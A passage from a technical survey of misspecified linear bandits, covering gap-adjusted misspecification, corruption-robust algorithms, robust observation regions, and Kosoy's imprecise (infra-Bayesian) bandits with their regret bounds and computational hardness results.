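where μ(x) is the true average reward. At the best action the gap is zero, so the function must be exact there. At any other action, the prediction is at most μ(x) + ρ·gap(x), which is below the best reward. The function thus has the same best action and the same maximum as the true rewards.

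If the second of the three actions had a reward of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the function with θ = 0.3 would satisfy the condition with ρ = 0.25. Its error would be 0.1 where the gap is 0.4 and 0.2 where the gap is 0.8. With the original reward of 0.8, the error at the second action is twice its gap, so the condition fails even though the function ranks the actions correctly. The condition limits underrating a bad action, which is harmless, as strictly as overrating it.

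The linear term disappears because the regret itself limits the error. Suppose LinUCB plays x and loses r = gap(x), and let x* be the best action. Since the linear function is exact at x*,

r = θ·x* − μ(x) ≤ θ·x* − θ·x + ρr

and therefore

r ≤ (θ·x* − θ·x)/(1 − ρ)

The numerator is the loss in an exactly linear problem, which is at most twice the ordinary bonus. Misspecification multiplies the regret by 1/(1 − ρ) instead of adding a fixed loss to every round.

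The confidence radius must still cover the deviations in past data. Each deviation is at most ρ times the loss in its round, and the losses shrink as the learner improves. If ρ is small enough, the deviations account for at most half of the squared radius, so a constant increase in the radius is enough. LinUCB then has regret of order √T and does not need ρ as an input.

Liu and colleagues' proof requires ρ to be below about 1/(8d√log(T/d)), or 0.0007 for 50 features and five million rounds. They remark that 1/√log T is still 0.19 after a trillion rounds, but this leaves out the factor of 1/(8d). Their limit is also stricter than necessary by a factor of √d, because the projection argument behind the widened LinUCB radius bounds the same sum of deviations more tightly. Using that argument would relax the limit to about 1/(8√(d·log(T/d))), or 0.005 in the same example.

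*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* removes the dependence on T with phased elimination. In each phase, the deviations at the remaining actions are at most ρ times the largest remaining loss, so they shrink along with the noise. The only change to the algorithm is to raise the elimination threshold from 2w to 8w. For ρ up to 1/(16√d), the regret is of order √(dT log(AT)), or d·log(AT)/Δ if there is also a smallest gap Δ.

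With 50 features, the model's error on an item may be at most about 0.009 times the item's gap, which is how much worse the item is than the best one. The model may be off by about 0.004 for an item with a gap of 0.5, and by less for better items. An error of 0.01 on any item violates the condition, because no gap exceeds 1.

The ratio cannot be much larger in general. In the hidden-action problem, the linear function is exact at the hidden action, and its error elsewhere is at most √(8 log A/d) times the gap. The problem satisfies the condition with this ratio, but the learner still must try the actions one by one. Liu and colleagues conjectured that some algorithm has regret of order √T/(1 − ρ) for every ρ below 1. No such bound can be independent of the number of actions, because the hidden-action problem with a million actions and 11,053 features has a ratio of only 0.1.

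Requiring the model to be exact at the best action is also strict. A weaker condition allows a constant offset between the linear function and the rewards, which the learner estimates by adding a feature that always equals 1. Another allows an error of up to ρ·gap(x) + ε. This brings back a linear term of order ε√d·T, but ε bounds only the error beyond ρ·gap(x). If ε is 0.001, the recommender's permanent loss is about 0.007 per round, ignoring constants.

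### Misspecification as corrupted rewards

A misspecified bandit is equivalent to an exactly linear one in which an adversary corrupts each reward by the model's error. If that error is at most ε for every action, the total corruption over T rounds is at most εT, so an algorithm that tolerates a corruption budget of C can handle misspecification by setting C = εT. For the recommender over five million rounds, the budget is 50,000.

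*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* measures the corruption budget C in two ways. If C is the total corruption of the actions actually played, the best possible regret is of order d√T + d·C. If C is the sum of the largest corruption of any action in each round, the best possible regret is of order d√T + √d·C. Under uniform misspecification, both budgets are at most εT, so the second bound gives the usual term ε√d·T, or 0.07 per round in the recommender, while the first gives εd·T, or 0.5 per round.

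Gap-adjusted errors make the first measure more useful. Each round's corruption is at most ρ times the loss in that round, so the whole budget is at most ρ times the regret. If a corruption-robust algorithm has regret of at most C₁√T + C₂·C, then, ignoring the difference between regret on the true and linear rewards,

Reg(T) ≤ C₁√T + C₂·ρ·Reg(T)

When C₂ρ is at most 1/4, the last term is at most a quarter of the left side, so the regret is at most (4/3)·C₁√T. The full theorem has a constant of 6 and an additional term of order √T for noise. The argument extends the self-bounding step of Liu and colleagues to any suitable algorithm. The learner needs to know C₁ and C₂ but not ρ.

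For linear bandits, C₂ is of order d·log T, so the reduction allows only ratios of order 1/(d·log T). *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* therefore adds a specialised algorithm that allows a ratio of order 1/√d, the same order as in the phased elimination result. The general reduction covers more settings and gives the first regret bounds of this kind for linear MDPs, where the error for a policy may grow with that policy's loss.

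### Rewards for which every fit picks the best action

In *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) place no limit on the misspecification error. They consider every weight vector that least squares could produce, however the measurements are divided among the actions. If the truly best action ranks first under all of these vectors, the rewards lie in what they call the robust observation region.

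A finite calculation shows whether given rewards lie in the region. For any d actions with linearly independent features, there is exactly one solution for the weights that fits their rewards exactly. Every least-squares estimate is a weighted average of these solutions, so it is enough to check that each solution ranks the best action first. In the three-action example, the solutions are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, and all three rank the best action first.

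The paper's example has two actions with feature values 3 and 1. Every positive θ favours the first action, so the region includes all pairs of positive rewards in which the first is larger. Rewards of 20 and 3 have an error of 2.75 and a gap of 17. Rewards of 20 and 18 are also in the region, although their error is 8.5 and their gap is only 2. With rewards of 1,000 and 999, the error is about 499 and the gap is 1.

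A small error does not guarantee membership. Suppose three actions have features 3, 2 and 0.01 and rewards 0.9, 0.6 and −0.001. The error is about 0.004 and the smallest gap is 0.3, but a learner that measures only the third action estimates θ = −0.1 and ranks the first action last. The gap-adjusted condition still holds, with a ratio of about 0.004, so neither condition implies the other.

With noisy rewards, the true averages must lie strictly inside the region, so that changes smaller than some δ keep them there. Unmodified LinUCB then has regret of order d√T. A learner that picks a random action in a share 1/√t of rounds and otherwise follows its fitted model has regret of the same order, with a different constant. Banerjee and Gopalan extend both results to contextual bandits with finitely many contexts, where every possible fit must rank the best action first in every context.

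These bounds do not show how long the initial phase is. The proof for the learner with random exploration applies only after that exploration has estimated every action's reward to within δ, which takes on the order of (K/(2δ²))² rounds with K actions. At δ = 0.05, that is 360,000 rounds for three actions and 4 × 10¹⁶ for a million. A learner that ignores the features has regret of order √(KT) whatever the rewards are, so this guarantee is no reason to use a badly misspecified model, but it helps explain why standard algorithms often work with one.

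For episodic problems, the paper gives a condition under which fitted Q-iteration, a form of LSVI without bonuses, finds the optimal policy from data collected by a fixed policy. The condition is that whenever the fitted values at the next step rank the best actions first, the fit at the current step does too. This result concerns the final policy and does not bound the regret incurred while collecting the data.

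### Checking the conditions and what happens if they fail

All the conditions depend on rewards that the learner has not yet observed:

| Condition | What it depends on | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| ε below about Δ/√d | Uniform error and smallest gap | A general bound with a linear term still covers SupLinUCB, but DS-OFUL can discard data it needs |
| ζ below about Δ/(√d·H²) | Same, over all states and steps | Cert-LSVI-UCB still loses less than about √d·H²·ζ in all but a limited number of episodes |
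| Error at most ρ·gap(x) | Error and gap at every action | Phased elimination keeps its general linear term, with larger constants |
| Robust observation region | Every average reward | LinUCB may settle on a worse action, as in the two-action problem |

The smallest gap, Δ, is especially likely to be tiny when the available actions change from round to round. Suppose a site offers 20 new items in each round, with mean rewards drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The best item leads the second by about 0.05 on average, but the smallest lead in five million rounds is about 10⁻⁸. Choosing the wrong item in such a near-tie loses almost no reward, but the near-tie makes Δ so small that the theorem no longer applies.

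Checking the robust region directly requires knowing all the rewards, and a designer who knows them already knows the best action. With a million items and 50 features, the check would also require solving about 10²³⁵ systems of equations. In simple cases, the designer can use knowledge of the problem's structure instead. For example, with one positive feature and positive rewards, every fit ranks the action with the largest feature value first, so the designer only has to know that this action is the best.

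If a condition fails, the random choices suggested earlier for checking the bonus can reveal a better action the learner has overlooked. Choosing randomly in 1% of rounds would itself cause linear regret, but doing so with probability 1/√t in round t adds regret of only order √T. Over five million rounds, that probability yields about 4,500 random choices, enough to test a few dozen actions well but far too few for a catalogue of a million items.

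## Robust models as an alternative to the linear term

A model can be true without being exact if it describes only part of what the environment does. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) develops this idea for bandits, and Appel and Kosoy extend it to other decision problems, including reinforcement learning. Their models assign each action a set of possible outcome distributions instead of a single one. Wider sets make it easier for a class to contain a true model, but they lower the reward that a true model guarantees. The regret bounds have no linear term because they compare the learner's reward with this guaranteed reward instead of the best achievable reward.

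### Guaranteed values and robust regret

Kosoy introduces the decision rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn has the chosen colour. People usually value bets on the second urn less, whichever colour they choose. No single probability of red can explain this, but a set of probabilities can. If the probability of red in the second urn may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst-case value of a bet on either colour is $40, compared with $50 for the first urn.

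In a robust bandit, the learner has to discover the sets. In each round it picks an action a, observes an outcome o and receives a reward r(a, o), where r is a known function. A model M assigns a closed convex set M(a) of outcome distributions to each action. The environment may use any distribution in the set and may change it from round to round, depending on the history and the current action. The guaranteed value of an action is

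f_M(a) = min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[r(a, o)]

and the regret against a model M is

Reg(M, T) = T · max over a of f_M(a) − min over e of E_e[Σₜ r(aₜ, oₜ)]

where e ranges over all environments consistent with M. The maximum of f_M is the maximin value. If every set contains a single distribution, this is ordinary regret. Several models can be true of the same environment, and a learner with low regret against all of them earns, on average, about as much as the highest guaranteed value among the true models, or more.

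One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Two roads lead from a residential area, one to the beach and one to a cinema, and a third road crosses both. The expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema is an unknown constant. The model leaves the split between them open because it depends on the weather, the films and the light settings. Suppose one setting makes beach drivers wait 10 seconds on average and cinema drivers 30, while another makes both wait 20. The second setting has the better guarantee, 20 seconds instead of 30. If everyone goes to the beach, drivers wait 10 seconds longer on average under the second setting than they would under the first, but robust regret does not count this loss.

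### Learning models defined by equations

Kosoy's main theorem covers models that restrict the average outcome by linear equations, as the traffic model does. The algorithm, a version of UCB, finds the still-plausible model with the highest guaranteed value and plays that model's best action. It repeats the action until the average outcome is enough to rule out a substantial part of the plausible set, then discards the models that do not fit.

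With finitely many outcomes, the regret is of order

Z²(1/σ + 1)·R·√(WT)

up to logarithmic factors. Z is the dimension of the space of models, and W is the number of independent equations. R acts as a condition number, a measure of how much the equations can magnify errors. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the set of possible distributions. At a shallow angle, a small error in the equations can greatly change which distributions they allow. Kosoy proves lower bounds showing that some dependence on both R and σ is unavoidable, although ordinary linear bandits need neither.

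### From estimates to decisions

Appel and Kosoy's more general theory adapts the decision-estimation coefficient from the section on learned models. For a given distribution over actions, some models are almost indistinguishable from the learner's current estimate. Each of these models has a gap between its best guaranteed value and the reward that the estimate predicts for the learner's actions. The learner chooses the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible, and the coefficient is the size of that gap.

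The robust version measures closeness in one direction only. A model is close to the estimate if the estimated distribution lies in or near the model's set, however large that set is. Appel and Kosoy call this version the fuzzy coefficient because its cutoff is gradual. A model at twice the permitted squared distance still counts with half its weight.

Their algorithm chooses the minimising distribution in each round, draws an action from it and updates the estimate. Its regret against a true model satisfies

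Reg(M, T) ≤ 2T·dec(√(β/T)) + α + 2Tδ

where dec is the fuzzy coefficient at the given distance and δ is a failure probability. β limits the total squared distance between the estimates and a true model, and α limits the total amount by which the estimates overpredict the reward. If dec shrinks in proportion to the distance and β grows only logarithmically, regret is of order √T.

Ordinary bounds do not need a separate α, because accurate estimates cannot overpredict for long. Suppose, however, that a robust model gives a correct lower bound of 0.7 on an action's average reward, which is actually 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 is consistent with the model, so it adds nothing to β, but it is too high by 0.1 in every round.

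Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of the distance, no algorithm has regret of order T^p for any p < 1. But when the coefficient shrinks like the square root of the distance, the upper bound is about T^(3/4) and the lower bound only about T^(1/2).

### Estimating with a prediction market

To produce the estimates, Appel and Kosoy simulate a prediction market. Each of N models has a bettor that starts with a share 1/(2N) of the total wealth. The market odds are the learner's estimate of the outcome distribution, and the algorithm sets them so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor with a true model profits on average whenever the odds lie outside its model's set. It cannot own more than the entire market, so its wealth can grow at most 2N-fold. This limits the total squared error to

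β = ln(2N/δ)

Another bettor, who profits when the odds overpredict the reward, limits α to √T·(2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))). For a million models and δ = 0.01, β is only 19.1. With the same δ, α is about 10,500 over five million rounds, or 0.002 per round.

This market requires finitely many models and outcomes. For an infinite class, Appel and Kosoy choose finitely many representative models and widen each one slightly, so that the widened models cover the whole class.

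### The new bounds beside the earlier ones

Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to robust linear bandits and to tabular robust decision processes. A tabular process has S states and A actions, and each state-action pair has a set of distributions over the reward and the next state. The learner chooses a policy for each episode of H steps. Up to logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

| Setting | Earlier bound | Appel and Kosoy |
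|---|---|---|
| Robust linear bandit, T rounds | Z²(1/σ + 1)R√(WT), from Kosoy | Z(1/σ + 1)R√(WT) |
| Tabular robust process, T episodes | H²(SA)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), from Tian and colleagues | H√(S³AT) |

A medical example from Kosoy shows the scale of the linear bounds. Every month a doctor chooses doses for a patient who may have symptoms A, B and C. The probability of A depends on the doses and one unknown number. The probability of C depends on the doses and on which of A and B are present, with one unknown number for each of the four combinations. The model does not constrain B, which doctors understand poorly. Written as equations, the problem has Z = 10, W = 5, σ = 1 and R of at most 12. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the earlier bound is about 5,400√T and the new one about 540√T. With rewards between 0 and 1, even the new bound guarantees nothing until about 290,000 months have passed.

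In the tabular setting, one factor of H in the earlier bound comes from a different reward scale. Without that factor, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions.

The tabular proof replaces each model with a much simpler one. The simpler model specifies one recommended action for each state and step, with a lower limit on that action's expected reward plus a function of the next state. It does not constrain the other actions. It is true whenever the original model is, and low regret against it implies low regret against the original. Neither of the new bounds comes with an efficient algorithm.

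### Where efficient learning is possible

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order √T for one class of robust linear bandits. Actions x and outcomes y are points in balls of any dimension, and the reward is linear in both. Each model restricts the average outcome by equations of the form Cy + Bx + d = 0, where the learner does not know C, B or d. The solutions must not meet the boundary of the outcome ball at too shallow an angle.

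The learner keeps a matrix V, which starts as the identity. After rescaling both balls to radius 1, it computes the penalty p(x, y) = wᵀV⁻¹w with w = (1, x, y). The penalty is small if the learner has already seen enough similar combinations of action and average outcome. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Give each action the score min over y of [r(x, y) + λp(x, y)], with λ = √T rounded up, and choose the action with the highest score.
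2. Play this action until n·p(x, ȳ) reaches 1, where n is the number of plays so far and ȳ is their average outcome.
3. Add n·wwᵀ to V, with w = (1, x, ȳ).

The penalty makes the scores optimistic, because a bad outcome lowers an action's score less if the learner has seen nothing like it. Each pass through the steps at least doubles the determinant of V, so there are about log T passes. Each pass adds at most order λ to the regret, and noise adds order 1/λ per round. The total is of order λ·log T + T/λ, which is about √T when λ is near √T. The authors' first algorithm used blocks of fixed length and had regret of order T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement to √T.

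The computational difficulty is in step 1, which maximises a minimum. Convex duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, leaving a quadratic problem with six constraints, whatever the dimension. A known algorithm solves such problems to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard:

- **Outcomes in a simplex.** A distribution over finitely many outcomes is a point in a simplex, so this change covers a very common kind of problem. An efficient learner could find the largest cut of a graph, the division of its vertices into two groups with the most edges between them.
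- **Actions in a polytope.** The same graph problem appears when the actions form a cube. If they form a simplex, the learner only has to consider its corners, and a standard adversarial bandit algorithm is efficient.
- **Equations whose outcome coefficients depend on the action.** An efficient learner could decide whether a graph contains a group of k vertices that are all connected to each other, called a clique.

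In all three cases, even finding the best action for a known model is hard. Learning is then hard too, because a planner could run the learner against simulated worst-case outcomes and return one of the actions it played.

Efficient planning does not guarantee an efficient learning algorithm either. In another example, the models and actions both correspond to groups of k vertices, and the best action for a model is the same group, so planning is easy. But when the feedback describes a graph, it is consistent with every model whose group is a clique in that graph, so a learner with low regret has to find a clique of size k. These worst-case results do not rule out fast algorithms for particular applications.

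### Widening a linear model by ε

Robust models and linear terms can handle the same misspecified linear bandit. Let θ·x be within ε of the true average reward μ(x) at every action. The widened model allows any average reward between θ·x − ε and θ·x + ε, so it is true. If x* is the best action, then

μ(x*) ≤ θ·x* + ε, and the best guaranteed value is at least θ·x* − ε

The guaranteed value is therefore at most 2ε below the true optimum, and

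ordinary regret ≤ robust regret + 2εT

A learner with sublinear robust regret thus has a linear term of 2εT against the true optimum. For the recommender with 50 features and ε = 0.01, this term is 0.02 per round instead of 0.07. It no longer includes the factor √d, and the limit is the same as for a learner that already has the nearest linear model.

In the original two-action problem, widening the nearest linear model by its error of 0.2 allows rewards of 0.1 to 0.5 for the first action and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The second action has the higher guaranteed reward, so a learner that always plays it has no robust regret. The learner still loses 0.1 per round relative to the first action, but under the new benchmark this loss is not part of the regret.

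If the designer does not know ε, the class can include versions of each model with different widths. The learner then competes with the best guarantee among those that are true. With 15 widths for each of a million models, the estimation term β rises only from 19.1 to 21.8, although the fuzzy coefficient must also remain small for the larger class.

### The hidden action again

A small linear term does not make the learning problem easier. In the hidden-action example with a million actions, 11,053 features and ε = 0.1, each action has a widened model in which that action pays at least 0.9 and all the others can pay 0. If the hidden action pays 0.9 and the others pay 0, the learner still has to try the actions one by one, and its expected robust regret over the first 500,000 rounds is at least about 340,000.

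In any bound of the form C√T, C must therefore be at least about 480 in this example, and at least of order √A for A actions. Since A can be exponential in d, no bound with C polynomial in d can hold for every feature set. Avoiding the linear term thus requires a larger C, which means the bound takes longer to become useful. With C = 480, the learning term takes 23 million rounds to fall to 0.1 per round.

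The published theorems for robust linear bandits do not cover widened linear models, because they require sets defined by equations. If the reward is the only feedback, such a set contains either a single average reward or the whole range, so it cannot be an interval of width 2ε. An interval would fit if the learner could also observe the deviation, since "reward minus deviation equals θ·x" is an equation. But that learner could subtract the deviation and would have no misspecification problem.

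Kosoy shows that inequalities can be much harder to learn than equations. In one family of examples, each model is close to half of a D-dimensional ball. As the models approach exact halves, the lower bound on regret approaches order T^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is T^0.98 for D = 100. Embedding the reward in a larger outcome space allows equations on its higher moments, but an interval constraint remains an inequality.

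Appel and Kosoy's general theorem does allow intervals. For the million widened models above, with individual rewards of 0 or 1, estimation adds little to the bound because β is only 19.1, but the coefficient is large. Whatever distribution the learner chooses, some action has a probability of at most one in a million, and the model that places the reward on that action is almost indistinguishable from an estimate of 0 everywhere. Calculating the coefficient for that estimate shows that the regret bound is vacuous for about the first 56 million rounds. The √(AT) bound for a learner that ignores the features becomes informative after about 1.2 million rounds.

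The recommender has only 50 features, and the hidden-action argument allows much faster learning with so few features. However, none of these theorems gives the recommender a useful bound with a linear term of 2εT.

### Choosing between the two benchmarks

The maximin benchmark can be far below the reward the learner could get. Suppose one action guarantees a reward of at least 0.5 and always gives exactly 0.5, while another guarantees only 0.3 but in fact always gives 0.8. A learner that always plays the first action has no robust regret but gets 0.3 less per round than it would from the second. A narrow set limits this loss, as in the 2ε calculation, but a set that allows almost anything does not.

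In return, the approximation no longer has to be good everywhere. If the allowed deviation is w(x) instead of ε, the same calculation shows that the guaranteed value is at most 2w(x*) below the optimum, so only the width at the best action x* matters. In the earlier example with a rare region, a robust model can allow deviations of 0.005 outside the region and any reward inside it. If the best action is outside, the guaranteed value is within 0.01 of the optimum, whereas the uniform bound has a linear term of 3.5. The designer has to either know where the region is or make learning harder by including models for many possible regions. If the best action is inside the region, the benchmark may miss most of that action's value.

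A robust model can also cover an environment that responds to the learner, such as the people in Appel and Kosoy's household example. Kosoy and Pathak add a two-player case in which realizability fails because both players are learning. Each may assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class, but a strategy that performs well against the whole class may not belong to it. If it doesn't, at least one player faces an opponent outside the class it assumed.

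A robust class must still contain a true model, because otherwise low regret within the class guarantees nothing. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows this for ordinary models with an example in which one action is always worse than the other, and the class contains only environments where observations are independent from round to round. The learner plays the worse action for as long as the observations alternate perfectly, and switches permanently when the pattern breaks. In any environment in the class, it plays the worse action for only about two rounds on average, but in an environment that really does alternate, it does so forever. The essay describes infra-Bayesianism, the wider research programme behind robust models, as promising, but calls the guarantees proved so far for infra-Bayesian agents in general environments "pretty weak".

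A bound with a linear term is usually the better choice when the environment is stable and the model has a small error at every action. It compares the learner with the true optimum, and practical algorithms such as LinUCB and SquareCB achieve it. Robust models suit problems where part of the environment is unpredictable or reacts to the learner, and where a good worst-case result is acceptable. They work best when the outcomes reveal more than the reward and equations can describe the stable part of the environment. Efficient algorithms for robust models so far exist only for special cases.

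### Adversarial and agnostic learning

Adversarial bandit algorithms also allow the environment to change, but they compare the learner with the best fixed action in hindsight, a benchmark at least as demanding as the guaranteed value. For A actions, the best possible regret is of order √(AT), even if the rewards follow no fixed distribution, so a problem with few actions does not need a robust model. With many actions, adversarial linear bandits have regret of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, but this bound requires the reward in each round to be an exactly linear function of the action. A misspecified linear model violates this condition. For example, the condition fails for the traffic lights if drivers suddenly change their routes when a light's duration crosses some threshold.

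In reinforcement learning, the hindsight benchmark can be unattainable in practice. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust decision processes from Tian and colleagues in which regret against the best choice in hindsight has a lower bound exponential in the episode length. This lower bound does not apply to regret against the maximin benchmark.

Kosoy and Pathak summarise the limits of agnostic learning, whose benchmark is the best policy in a given class. Even in supervised learning, the agnostic problem is computationally intractable for many natural classes that are easy to learn under realizability. In bandits, regret can grow with the square root of the number of policies, and impossibility results exist for infinite policy classes. In reinforcement learning, agnostic learning usually requires too much data, even with unlimited computing power, and good sample bounds exist only for very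 simple problems.
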